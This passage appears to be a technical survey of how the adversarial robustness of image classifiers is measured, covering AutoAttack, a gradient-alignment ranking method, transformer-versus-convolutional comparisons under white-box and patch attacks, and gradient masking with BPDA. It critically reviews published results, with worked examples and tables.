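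The differences between AutoAttack and AutoAE are tiny on the top-ranked networks, where they matter most. On the ten networks that led the $\ell_\infty$ table for CIFAR-10 in January 2022, AutoAE's accuracy figures were 0.01 to 0.09 points lower than AutoAttack's, a difference of at most nine images out of 10,000. For the first-placed network, accuracy was 66.58 per cent under AutoAttack and 66.53 per cent under AutoAE. AutoAE drew most of its attacks from the same families as AutoAttack, including both versions of APGD, so both could miss the same adversarial examples. Even so, the comparison gives no sign that AutoAttack was missing much on these networks. It mainly shows that a shorter ensemble, limited to 1,000 iterations, can evaluate them about as well.

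AutoAttack has been less reliable in other settings, such as the $\ell_2$ tests by Scionis and colleagues. MeanSparse shows that a small addition to a network can be enough to make AutoAttack's results misleading. A designer who keeps adjusting a defence until AutoAttack fails may cause this kind of error unintentionally.

The attack code is another source of error. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues compared more than 800 attack configurations by their "optimality", which measures how close an attack comes to the best result any attack achieved on the same network. Very few attacks did consistently well. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), which summarises the benchmark, reports that one attack's optimality on CIFAR-10 was 90.9 per cent in the AdvLib library and 26 per cent in the ART library. AutoAttack largely avoids this problem because its designers distribute it as a single package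 with fixed settings.

AutoAttack's main practical drawback is the amount of computation it needs. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report that AutoAttack took about 5.4 hours to test Swin-L, a large vision transformer, on 1,000 images with an H100 graphics processor, or about 19 seconds per image. RobustBench uses 5,000 images for ImageNet, so a full test of this network would take about 27 hours at the same rate. A team comparing dozens of versions of a model during development can't easily run a test this long on each one.

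### Ranking models without attacking them

Wang and colleagues propose a much faster method, Structural Gradient Alignment (SGA), which computes gradients but never produces an adversarial example. Its premise is that a robust network's input gradient tends to follow the outlines of objects in the image, while a fragile network's gradient is more scattered. SGA scores a network as follows:

1. Take a few images, such as ten public photographs of faces or scenes. They need no labels and need not resemble the data the network was trained on.
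2. For each image, compute the input gradient of the cross-entropy for the class that the network itself predicts.
3. Reduce the gradient to its signs, and convert both the gradient and the image to greyscale.
4. Smooth both pictures, find the edges in each, and keep only the strongest edges.
5. Measure how well the two sets of edges overlap, and average the result over the images.

The Dice score, one of the overlap measures, is twice the number of shared edge pixels divided by the total number of edge pixels in both pictures. If each picture has 100 edge pixels and they share 60, the score is 0.6.

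SGA ranked 14 ImageNet classifiers in about 18 seconds. It is fast because it computes only one gradient for each of ten images, and FGSM took about as long on the same ten. AutoAttack took 5.4 hours, but this was for one network and 1,000 images, so the times are not directly comparable.

Wang and colleagues compared SGA's rankings with those from a 50-step PGD attack. Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of models that both methods rank in the same order, so a random ranking would score about 50 per cent. Agreement averaged 83.72 per cent across four groups of models and two sources of images, but it varied widely between groups.

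| Group of models | Number | Agreement, faces (%) | Agreement, scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, ℓ2 | 13 | 96.94 | 95.81 |
| Image classifiers, ℓ∞ | 14 | 86.51 | 87.45 |
| Models that match images to text | 7 | 80.10 | 76.86 |
| Models that answer questions about images | 5 | 76.20 | 69.90 |

These figures show that a few gradients help predict which of two models will do better under attack, particularly for ordinary classifiers. The 14 classifiers in the $\ell_\infty$ group form 91 pairs, and SGA and PGD ranked about 12 of these pairs in opposite orders.

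Agreement on how models rank is a much weaker result than a measurement of their robustness. SGA doesn't measure what share of images a network would classify correctly at 8/255, and it could rank a group perfectly even if every network in it had almost no robustness. Pairwise agreement also weights every pair equally, whether the two models differ by 40 points or a tenth of a point. A method could score well by separating strong models from weak ones while failing to distinguish between the leading candidates, which is often what a buyer or developer needs to do.

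The PGD ranking is only an estimate, and Wang and colleagues do not treat it as ground truth. When they replaced it with AutoAttack's ranking for the $\ell_\infty$ classifiers, the two rankings differed on three of the 91 pairs. Using AutoAttack as the reference raised SGA's agreement slightly, to 89.74 per cent with faces and 88.86 per cent with scenes. However, if both attacks misestimate a model's robustness in the same way, agreement with them is no evidence that SGA ranked it correctly.

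The alignment of edges also may not explain the whole result. Wang and colleagues shuffled the positions of the gradient values, which destroys any outlines but keeps the values. Average agreement fell from 83.72 to 62.08 per cent, which supports their premise. But it fell by only 7 to 8 points for the two groups of ordinary classifiers tested with faces, so much of the signal there must come from something other than outlines.

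SGA's results also depend on its settings for smoothing and edge detection. It has 4,608 possible combinations and normally uses the one that spreads the models' scores most widely. When Wang and colleagues instead picked the combination that best matched the PGD ranking, agreement rose to 97.82 per cent. They take this as a sign of what SGA could achieve with better settings, but picking the best of 4,608 combinations by their match to the PGD ranking would make even a poor method look good, especially with only five models.

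SGA also depends on the cross-entropy gradient, so it has the same weakness that the ballot classifiers exposed. If that gradient rounds to zero, the gradient picture has no edges and the Dice score is zero, however robust the network is. Wang and colleagues recommend SGA as a first screening step, to decide which models to attack thoroughly. Occasional ranking errors do little harm in screening as long as the best model is not discarded, but in their group of seven models that match images to text, SGA usually ranked PGD's top model fifth.

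## Do vision transformers resist these attacks better than convolutional networks?

Researchers developed the standard attacks using convolutional networks, and early comparisons suggested that vision transformers resisted them better. Stronger attacks removed most of that advantage. Both kinds of network lose nearly all their accuracy at commonly tested perturbation sizes without adversarial training. Among adversarially trained networks, the best transformers and the best convolutional networks are within about two percentage points of each other on ImageNet, and the choice of training method makes a much larger difference.

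### How the gradient gets back to the pixels

A vision transformer turns each patch of pixel values $p_i$ into a token $t_i = Ep_i + c_i$, where $E$ is a learned matrix and $c_i$ is the code for the patch's position. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_{p_i}L = E^\top\,\nabla_{t_i}L$$

A patch of 16 by 16 colour pixels has 768 values, all of which affect the network through the patch's single token. In a convolutional network, a three-by-three filter that moves one pixel at a time covers each interior pixel in nine overlapping positions, so the pixel's gradient adds up nine contributions from each filter.

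The larger difference is in the attention layers. Each token $i$ has a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, all linear functions of the token. The score $s_{ij} = q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the query, measures how well token $j$ matches what token $i$ is looking for. Softmax over $j$ turns the scores into weights $a_{ij}$, and the output is $o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}v_j$. A small change to the image changes this output by

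$$do_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,dv_j \;+\; \sum_j a_{ij}\,(v_j - o_i)\,ds_{ij}$$

The terms in $dv_j$ come from changes in the content of the tokens, and the terms in $ds_{ij}$ come from changes in how much weight each token gets. A convolution has no equivalent of the $ds_{ij}$ terms, because its weights stay fixed after training. An attacker can therefore target a transformer by distorting the content of a patch's token or by giving that token too much weight.

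The gradient through the attention scores can vanish because its factor $a_{ij}(v_j - o_i)$ is close to zero when the weight $a_{ij}$ is near 0, and also when it is near 1, since $o_i$ is then almost equal to $v_j$. With two tokens, this factor is proportional to the product of the two weights, which is 0.25 when the scores are equal and about 0.000045 when they are 10 apart, so the gradient through the scores is some 5,500 times smaller. Cross-entropy saturates in the same way when the logits are far apart, but saturated attention removes less of the gradient, because gradients still flow through the values and through the skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output. An attacker still gets a usable gradient, but it can badly underestimate the effect of a large change to a patch that currently has almost no weight.

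Layer normalisation takes each token, subtracts the mean of its coordinates and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$. If $h$ is the gradient at the normalised token $\hat t$, the gradient before normalisation is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\left(h - \mathrm{mean}(h) - \hat t\cdot\mathrm{mean}(h\odot\hat t)\right)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The two subtracted terms remove the directions that have no effect on the output: adding a constant to every coordinate, and stretching them all about their mean. Making a token ten times larger leaves the output unchanged and makes its gradient ten times smaller. Many convolutional networks use batch normalisation instead, which has a fixed mean and standard deviation after training, so at prediction time it is an ordinary linear rescaling.

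White-box attacks such as FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner run on a transformer without modification, because backpropagation works through all its operations. The differences between transformers and convolutional networks matter for attacks that alter only a few patches, and for attacks that transfer adversarial examples from one kind of network to the other.

### The early claim and its confounds

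Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared the two designs under PGD in 2021. *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde, 2021) summarises their finding that transformers pre-trained on very large datasets were at least as robust as ResNets, a family of convolutional networks with skip connections. The pre-training condition matters because the networks people usually compare differ in much more than architecture. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (Gu, Tresp and Qin, 2021) sets out some of these differences.

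| Network | Kind | Pre-training | Data augmentation | Input width (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Convolutional | No | No | 224 |
| BiT | Convolutional | Yes | No | 480 |
| ViT | Transformer | Yes | No | 224 or 384 |
| DeiT | Transformer | No | Yes | 224 or 384 |

A comparison of ViT with ResNet therefore also compares a pre-trained model with one that was not pre-trained. Gu and colleagues found that two techniques used in BiT, weight standardisation and group normalisation, also significantly affected robustness.

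Model size and image size also confound the Frank–Wolfe comparison by Korotkova and Katrutsa. The transformer has 85.81 million parameters, about 100 times as many as the ResNet-56, which has 0.86 million. The transformer also takes CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, and the attack changes the enlarged image, so the attacker can adjust 49 times as many values as the original image has. An attacker who had to submit the small image would need to send the gradient back through the enlargement and would have less freedom.

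### Six white-box attacks on ordinarily trained networks

Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, tested whether the claimed advantage held under stronger attacks. They attacked ViTs, BiT networks and ResNets, none adversarially trained, with FGSM, PGD, the momentum iterative method, the Carlini–Wagner attack, APGD and BPDA, which substitutes smooth approximations for operations that block gradients. BiT is convolutional but pre-trained on large datasets, so including it partly separates the effect of pre-training from that of attention.

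Each test used 1,000 images that the network classified correctly before the attack. The table covers four of the eight CIFAR-10 networks and gives the percentage of these images that each still classified correctly under attack, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031.

| Network | FGSM | PGD | BPDA | Momentum | Carlini–Wagner | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 39.5 | 0.0 | 20.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
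| ViT-L-16 | 56.3 | 1.2 | 28.7 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BiT-M-R101x3 | 85.2 | 0.0 | 17.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-164 | 29.0 | 0.0 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

All eight networks scored zero under APGD and Carlini–Wagner. The seven ImageNet networks also scored zero under PGD, at a budget of 0.062, about four times the usual one today. Someone who ran only FGSM would conclude instead that transformers are more robust than ResNets, and that a large pre-trained convolutional network is more robust than either.

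Mahmood and colleagues included BPDA to check that the attention layers were not masking gradients. It was less effective than PGD on every network, as expected, because replacing a working gradient with an approximation can only lose information. Attacks using the true gradient succeeded on every image, which is stronger evidence against masking.

They conclude that transformers are just as vulnerable as the other networks. The figures support this at the budgets they tested, but scores of zero can't show which kind of network would stay more accurate under attack at smaller budgets. Comparing them there would take a minimum-distance attack or a curve of accuracy against budget.

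The FGSM ranking reverses between two studies that used nearly the same budget. Mahmood and colleagues measured 23.0 per cent for ResNet-56, well below all their transformers, while Korotkova and Katrutsa measured 50.72 per cent for their ResNet-56 and 22.58 per cent for their transformer. The studies used different trained networks and different sets of images, so a single-step result may depend more on these details than on the architecture.

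### Attacks on a few patches

A transformer takes in each image patch as a single token, so an attacker might do better by changing a few whole patches than by changing every pixel slightly. Gu and colleagues tested this by comparing DeiT-small with ResNet-50 and DeiT-tiny with ResNet-18. The networks in each pair were similar in size and in accuracy on unaltered images, and the team trained both ResNets with the same settings used for DeiT.

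Their attack replaces one or more of the 196 patches with random noise, then runs 10,000 gradient steps of 2/255 to raise the cross-entropy. The new pixels can take any valid value. The table gives the percentage of images each network misclassified as a result.

| Patches altered | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small | ResNet-18 | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6 | 61.5 | 39.4 | 63.3 |
| 2 | 59.3 | 95.4 | 73.8 | 95.8 |
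| 4 | 87.2 | 100 | 96.1 | 100 |

An attack on one patch, about half a per cent of the image, fooled DeiT-small twice as often as ResNet-50. DeiT-small did better than ResNet-50 when the patches had natural corruptions, such as noise or blur. With 96 corrupted patches, it misclassified 7.4 per cent of images, compared with 18.2 per cent for ResNet-50.

Gu and colleagues explain both results by attention. A transformer can give little weight to a patch of noise, but an attacker can design a patch that attracts weight. They found that the adversarial patch contained 1.98 per cent of the input gradient on DeiT-small, about four times its share of the image, and 0.42 per cent on ResNet-50, slightly less than its share. DeiT-tiny was about equally vulnerable wherever the patch was placed, while the attack on ResNet-18 worked best near the centre. To stop any single patch from dominating, they raised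 the temperature of the softmax inside the attention layers, which spreads the weights more evenly.

The design favours attacks on transformers in one respect, because the altered patches line up exactly with the patches that DeiT reads as tokens. Experiments by Joshi and colleagues suggest that this matters. Their attack computes the norm of the gradient within each patch, selects the patches where it is largest, and takes gradient steps on those alone. Transformers did as well as ResNets or better when the altered squares were smaller than a token, but did worse as the squares approached the size of a token.

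With one full patch altered, Joshi and colleagues measured accuracies of 13.62 per cent for ViT, 17.94 for a version of DeiT trained with a teacher network, 19.90 for ResNet-50 and 49.50 for ResNet-101. The gap of about 30 points that they stress between ResNets and transformers comes from ResNet-101. ResNet-50 beat the best transformer by two points, or six of the 300 test images. When they altered five patches by one grey level per value, accuracy was 31.22 per cent for ResNet-50 and 15.28 for ViT, but 11.62 for a wide ResNet. Their description of the set-up gives this budget as eight grey levels. The networks were trained differently, so Gu and colleagues' matched pairs are better evidence that attention itself makes patch attacks easier.

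Joshi and colleagues overstate how far their results contradict the early claim. A network can be relatively robust to slight changes across the whole image and still be easy to fool with a large change in one place.

Patch-Fool, which Fu and colleagues published in 2022, attacks the attention weights more directly. It selects a patch that already receives a lot of attention and adds a loss term that rewards further increases in the weight other tokens assign to that patch. Starting with such a patch helps because the gradient through the attention scores is tiny for a patch whose weight is close to zero.

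### Transfer, and the self-attention gradient attack

Adversarial examples transfer poorly between the two kinds of network. Mahmood and colleagues attacked each network with FGSM, PGD and the momentum method, and recorded the highest of the three success rates on every other network. On CIFAR-10, examples built on ResNet-56 fooled ResNet-164 on 87.2 per cent of images but ViT-L-16 on only 5.3 per cent. Examples built on ViT-L-16 fooled ResNet-56 on 13.0 per cent. The rates were higher between ImageNet networks, where transformers were the better source. Examples from ViT-L-16 fooled ResNet-50 on 43.7 per cent of images, compared with 18.8 per cent in the other direction.

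This suggests a defence that holds one network of each kind and picks one at random for every image. On ImageNet, the momentum attack on ViT-L-16 always succeeds, but its examples fool the largest BiT network only 26.3 per cent of the time. The average success rate would be

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(100 + 26.3) = 63.15 \text{ per cent}$$

and the defence would seem to have 36.85 per cent robust accuracy. That estimate assumes an attacker who uses only one network's gradient. A white-box attacker has both networks and can look for an image that fools both.

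The self-attention gradient attack (SAGA), which Mahmood and colleagues designed for this purpose, takes steps of size $\varepsilon_s$ along the sign of a blended gradient:

$$x^{(i+1)} = x^{(i)} + \varepsilon_s\,\mathrm{sign}\left(G(x^{(i)})\right), \qquad G(x) = \sum_{k\in K}\alpha_k\,\nabla_x L_k + \sum_{v\in V}\alpha_v\,\phi_v\odot\nabla_x L_v$$

Here $K$ is the set of convolutional networks, $V$ is the set of transformers, and the attacker chooses the weights $\alpha$. The attention map $\phi_v$ estimates how much each part of the image contributes to the transformer's final state:

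$$\phi_v = \left(\prod_{l}\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(0.5\,W_{l,h} + 0.5\,I\right)\right]\right)\odot x$$

Each layer has $H$ heads, which are separate attention calculations that run in parallel, and $W_{l,h}$ is the matrix of attention weights for head $h$ in layer $l$. The identity matrix $I$ stands for the skip connection. Multiplying the layers' matrices together traces influence from the last layer back to the patches, and the attack then scales the result by the image.

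Attention weights and pixel values are never negative, so neither is $\phi_v$. Multiplying a gradient by $\phi_v$ therefore leaves its signs unchanged, apart from any entries set to zero, so SAGA takes essentially the same steps as PGD against a single transformer. The map matters only where the two networks' gradients have opposite signs. Suppose that at one pixel value the convolutional network's gradient is +3, the transformer's is −5, and both weights are 1. If $\phi_v$ is 0.9, the sum is −1.5 and the step follows the transformer, but if $\phi_v$ is 0.2, the sum is +2 and the step follows the convolutional network.

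SAGA succeeded against the random pair on 74.0 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, 84.4 per cent of CIFAR-100 images and 91.8 per cent of ImageNet images. The ImageNet defence therefore has at most 8.2 per cent robust accuracy on images it classified correctly before the attack, instead of the 36.85 per cent that the transfer rate implied. The same kind of defence did far better against attackers without the weights. On CIFAR-10, it kept 57 per cent accuracy against an attacker who had all the training data and could query the system to train a substitute.

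The experiments do not show how much the attention map contributes. SAGA did better than simply adding the two gradients, but that simpler attack left out the weights $\alpha$ as well as the attention map, so the weights alone might explain the improvement. Mondal and Jagtap report that, for vision transformers, this way of tracing attention often gives noisy maps that don't distinguish between classes.

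### Do the standard attacks understate the weakness of transformers?

Testing a transformer with examples built on a convolutional network overstates its robustness. ViT-L-16 has almost 95 per cent accuracy against the ResNet-56 examples, but attacks on its own gradients reduce its accuracy to zero. Ordinarily trained transformers have little robust accuracy against attacks on their own gradients, at least at the budgets that Mahmood and colleagues used.

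Adversarially trained transformers keep much of their accuracy under attack, so a weakness in the attack could matter more. Saturated attention could cause such a weakness. If a patch has almost no attention weight, its gradient may be too small to show that a larger change would attract attention, and PGD might never reach that change. This is less of a concern than for patch attacks, because a small $\ell_\infty$ budget limits how far any patch can change. AutoAttack also includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. A more direct test would run the unmodified transformer forwards but compute the gradient with a higher attention temperature. If accuracy under this attack fell well below accuracy under AutoAttack, saturation would be a likely explanation.

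Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, argue that transformers have noisier gradients, which make adversarial perturbations harder to find during training. They averaged the length of the input gradient over each batch of images and measured how much this average varied between batches. Relative to its mean, the variation was 0.345 for the transformer ViT-B/16, compared with 0.268 for the convolutional network DenseNet-121 and 0.247 for ResNet-18, also convolutional. This is weak evidence that attacks on transformers fail, because it concerns the gradient's length, and PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget uses only the signs of the gradient's components.

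### Adversarially trained networks on ImageNet

Modern designs mix features of the two kinds of network. Swin is a transformer that applies attention within small windows and works at progressively coarser resolution, as convolutional networks do. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows many features from transformers. A "ConvStem" replaces a network's patch embedding with a few convolutional layers.

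Wang and colleagues compared their gradient-alignment scores with attack results, and they list RobustBench figures for 14 ImageNet networks. The table gives percentage accuracy for ten of them, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255.

| Network | Kind | Unaltered images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L with MeanSparse | Transformer | 78.80 | 58.92 |
| ConvNeXt-L with MeanSparse | Convolutional | 77.92 | 58.22 |
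| Swin-B, trained 2023 | Transformer | 76.16 | 56.16 |
| ViT-B with ConvStem | Transformer | 76.62 | 54.66 |
| ConvNeXt-B, trained 2023 | Convolutional | 76.76 | 54.54 |
| ConvNeXt-S with ConvStem | Convolutional | 74.82 | 52.84 |
| ViT-S with ConvStem | Transformer | 72.56 | 48.08 |
| Swin-B, trained 2022 | Transformer | 74.66 | 38.30 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | Convolutional | 68.46 | 38.14 |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 62.56 | 29.22 |

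For comparison, the 30 ImageNet models in *VanillaBench* average 46.69 per cent under attack.

The best transformer is slightly ahead of the best convolutional network, by 0.7 points, but both use MeanSparse, the added operation that made AutoAttack's CIFAR-10 results misleading. Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B from 2023 make a fairer comparison because the same group trained both, and the transformer, Swin-B, leads by 1.6 points. Swin-B also led by about four points when Wang and colleagues ran 50-step PGD at 8/255. Among the smaller networks with a ConvStem, ConvNeXt-S leads ViT-S by 4.8 points, but it has roughly twice as many parameters.

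Training affects robustness far more than the choice between a transformer and a convolutional network. The two Swin-B networks have the same basic architecture and nearly the same accuracy on unaltered images, but their accuracy under AutoAttack differs by almost 18 percentage points, and the older one does no better than a WideResNet.

Counting the transformers and convolutional networks near the top of the leaderboard would be misleading, because many entries are related. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) excluded seven of the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models in February 2025 because it needed models that were independent of one ConvNeXt-L and one Swin-L. The seven were those two networks, their smaller variants and three models built on them.

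### Comparisons that control for training

Bai and colleagues made an early matched comparison in 2021, using ResNet-50 and DeiT-small, which are similar in size. After adversarial training, the transformer resisted attacks better. The gap closed when they replaced the ResNet's activation function, which has a sharp corner at zero, with the smooth one that transformers use. The apparent advantage of attention had therefore come from the activation function, which either design can use.

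*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) also found that small changes mattered, above all replacing the patch embedding with a ConvStem. ConvNeXt with a ConvStem had the best $\ell_\infty$ robustness across a range of model sizes, while ViT with a ConvStem was the most robust to $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, which were not used in training either network. The more robust design can therefore depend on the norm, even when the same group trains both.

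*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares pre-trained networks after adapting them to new tasks with adversarial training. Among networks trained for five passes through the data with all weights free to change, the top four were versions of two convolutional networks, ConvNeXt-T and ResNet-50, that had also had adversarial training during pre-training. A ViT-S transformer came 18th, and a ViT-B transformer with adversarial pre-training came 23rd. But ConvNeXt-B, a larger convolutional network, came 24th despite adversarial pre-training, so architecture alone doesn't explain the ranking.

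Wei and colleagues applied the same adversarial training methods to several architectures on CIFAR-10 and tested them with AutoAttack at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. With two of the established methods, DenseNet-121 had 61.03 and 62.68 per cent accuracy under attack, while ViT-B/16 had 52.39 and 48.53 per cent. The transformer was also less accurate on unaltered images, at 74.14 and 70.90 per cent. They attribute this partly to underfitting, because transformers lack the built-in assumptions about nearby pixels that help convolutional networks learn from small datasets. Training both networks the same way removes one confound, but here it puts the transformer at a disadvantage, because it learns from only 50,000 small images without its usual pre-training.

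## When gradients mislead: masking and adaptive attacks

When an attack finds no adversarial example within the budget, either none exists or the attack missed it. Gradient masking is a common reason for missing one. Athalye and colleagues apply the term to any defence that leaves an attacker without useful gradients. The adversarial examples still exist, so an attacker can find them by searching another way. Defensive distillation masked gradients, and so did the ballot classifiers whose gradients rounded to zero.

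*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) distinguishes masking from robustness by following the gradient away from an image and plotting the loss. In an undefended network, the loss rises quickly and stays high. In a robust network, it rises much less because the class boundary is farther away. In a masked network, it rises sharply right next to the image and then falls again. The boundary may be no farther away than in the undefended network, but the gradient no longer points towards it.

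### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

Some networks learn to mask their gradients during training, as in the catastrophic overfitting that Wong and colleagues observed. Other defences mask gradients because of how their designers built them. Athalye and colleagues call this second case "obfuscated gradients" and distinguish three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. The usual cause is a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding, or a numerical error in the calculation.
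- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next, because the defence draws random numbers. An attacker can average them over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT).
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from defences that process the image in a long loop. The chain rule multiplies in one factor for every pass through the loop. If each factor is 0.5, fifty passes shrink the gradient by about $10^{15}$, and if each is 2, they enlarge it by as much.

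### BPDA on a pixel quantiser

Suppose a defence tries to erase small perturbations by rounding every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel value almost never changes the rounded value, so the derivative is zero except at thresholds such as 104, where the rounded value jumps from 96 to 112 and the derivative does not exist. PGD steps along the sign of the gradient, so it does not move when the gradient is zero.

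Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, runs the real defence forwards but uses a smooth substitute for the rounding when it computes the gradient. Rounding changes each value by at most 8 here, so the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a derivative of 1, is a reasonable substitute. If $q$ is the rounding and $L$ is the loss of the classifier behind it, then

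$$\nabla_x L(q(x)) \approx \nabla_u L(u)\,\Big|_{u=q(x)}$$

In other words, the attacker computes the gradient at the rounded image and applies it to the unrounded one.

Suppose a two-pixel image has values 100 and 60, and the attack has a budget of 8 and a step size of 3. The loss is $u_1 - u_2/2 - 84$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the rounded pixel values and a positive loss means a misclassification. The substitute gradient is $(1, -0.5)$, so each step raises the first value and lowers the second.

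| Stage | Pixel values | After rounding | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100, 60 | 96, 64 | −20 |
| Step 1 | 103, 57 | 96, 64 | −20 |
| Step 2 | 106, 54 | 112, 48 | +4 |

The first step brings both values close to a threshold, which seems to achieve nothing until the second step takes them across. BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack because its substitute gradient is inexact.

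The forward pass has to use the real rounding. If the attacker removed it from both passes, the highest loss within the budget would be −2, at (108, 52), and the attack would fail on an image that the defended classifier gets wrong. Athalye and colleagues found in practice that using the substitute in both passes was useless against one defence and many times less effective against another.

They used the identity in the same way against coarser rounding of pixel values and JPEG compression, two defences that Guo and colleagues had tested. JPEG rounds the frequency components of small blocks of the image, so its true derivative is equally unhelpful, but its output is close enough to its input for the identity to serve as a substitute. For other operations the attacker needs a different substitute, such as the one that lowered the measured accuracy of the MeanSparse networks.

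### The 2018 case study

Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. These were all the accepted defences that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, each under the threat model specified in its paper.

Three of the seven papers proposed randomised defences, which need to be attacked using expectation over transformation (EOT). The table gives CIFAR-10 results for two of the other four, at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031.

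| Defence | Accuracy claimed (%) | Accuracy under the new attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50 | 0 |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80 | 30 |
| PixelDefend | 46 | 9 |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a string of bits, one per threshold, where a bit is 1 if the value exceeds its threshold and 0 otherwise. With ten thresholds, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Each bit is a step function of the pixel value and has no useful derivative, so for the backward pass the attackers replaced each step with a ramp that stays at zero up to the threshold and then rises with a slope of 1.

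The combined defence did worse than adversarial training alone, which kept 47 per cent accuracy at the same budget. Its designers had trained it against their own weak attack on the switches, so the network never learned to resist a strong one.

PixelDefend uses a generative model to move each image towards a more probable one before classifying it. Its designers dismissed attacking the whole system because gradients vanish in the long loop that modifies the image, and the attack requires a lot of computation. BPDA removed the need to differentiate through this loop.

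Defense-GAN also has a loop, which searches for the image closest to the input among those its generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues avoided the loop by searching over the generator's input $z$. A perfect version of the defence would leave every candidate $x = G(z)$ unchanged, and they found adversarial examples among these candidates on MNIST. The real defence searches imperfectly and altered many of them, so a second attack, using BPDA, was only a partial success, working 45 per cent of the time. The attack's failures are weak support for the idea behind Defense-GAN, because they depend on the defence's search going wrong.

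The other deterministic method was a detector that measures how an image relates to its neighbours. High-confidence adversarial examples made for the unprotected classifier, without targeting the detector, reduced accuracy to 5 per cent. Its designers told Athalye and colleagues that they had not meant the detector as a defence.

The two defences without obfuscated gradients were adversarial training and a variant of it. The attacks did not disprove the claims made for either.

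### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients:

- A one-step attack does more damage than an iterated one, so the iterated attack is probably getting stuck.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation succeeds on fewer than 100 per cent of images.
- Random sampling of 100,000 or more points within the budget finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
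- A much larger budget does not produce many more errors.

The results in the thermometer encoding paper showed one of these signs. With adversarial training, the defence kept 80 per cent accuracy under the white-box attack but only 67 per cent on examples transferred from another network.

Gomes applied most of these checks to CIFAR-10 networks and also checked for a large gap between a one-step attack and stronger ones. The table shows percentage accuracy for four of the networks. SPSA is a black-box attack that estimates gradients from random changes. Most figures are multiples of 0.5, which suggests a sample of only about 200 images.

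| Network | No attack | FGSM, 8/255 | FGSM, 16/255 | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, no limit | SPSA, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on PGD, 8/255 | 66.0 | 35.0 | 17.0 | 29.5 | 0.0 | 39.0 | 27.5 |
| Trained on FGSM, 16/255 | 71.0 | 77.0 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 91.5 | 76.0 | 74.5 | 73.5 | 4.0 | 73.0 | 39.0 |
| Feature scattering | 87.0 | 71.5 | 71.0 | 67.5 | 0.0 | 67.0 | 39.0 |

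The network trained on PGD behaves as expected. The one trained on FGSM is more accurate under FGSM than with no attack, and more accurate still at the larger budget, so its gradient at the original image is misleading. Adversarial interpolation was used to train the Zhang and Xu network, which AutoAttack had shown to be less robust than claimed. It keeps 4 per cent accuracy under PGD with no limit on the perturbation, which would be impossible under a competent attack.

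Gradient masking is harder to detect in feature scattering. Unbounded PGD succeeds on every image, and the black-box attack beats PGD by only half a point, or about one image. But AutoAttack lowers the defence's accuracy by 28.5 points more than PGD does.

### When a defence passes the list

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) report in *Guidance Through Surrogate* that feature scattering and a similar defence generally pass the listed tests for masking, although their gradients are masked. They trace this to label smoothing, a training technique that spreads some of the target probability over the wrong classes. At a smoothing factor of 0.75 on CIFAR-10, the network is trained to give the true class a probability of 0.25 and each of the other nine about 0.083.

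To test the explanation, they trained a ResNet-18 on FGSM examples with a large random start and varied only the smoothing. Accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 0 to about 75 per cent. That would put a small network trained with a one-step attack ahead of the best network on RobustBench in April 2026, so it is not a believable measure of robustness. Training with ten attack steps instead of one greatly reduced the effect.

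*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample that uses randomness. It cites eight papers that treated the absence of all five signs as proof of sound gradients, although Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might be incomplete. One of the eight introduced Parametric Noise Injection and reported that it shows none of the signs. This defence adds random noise to a network's weights or internal values and learns during training how much to add.

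Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained networks with and without the noise, and attacked them with ten-step PGD at 4/255. They then repeated the attack, averaging each gradient over 25 draws of the noise for ResNet-50 and 5 for the transformer DeiT-S. Averaging makes no difference for a network without noise.

| Network | No attack (%) | PGD (%) | PGD, averaged gradients (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
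| ResNet-50 | 78.12 | 50.94 | same |
| ResNet-50 with noise | 82.02 | 60.60 | 44.50 |
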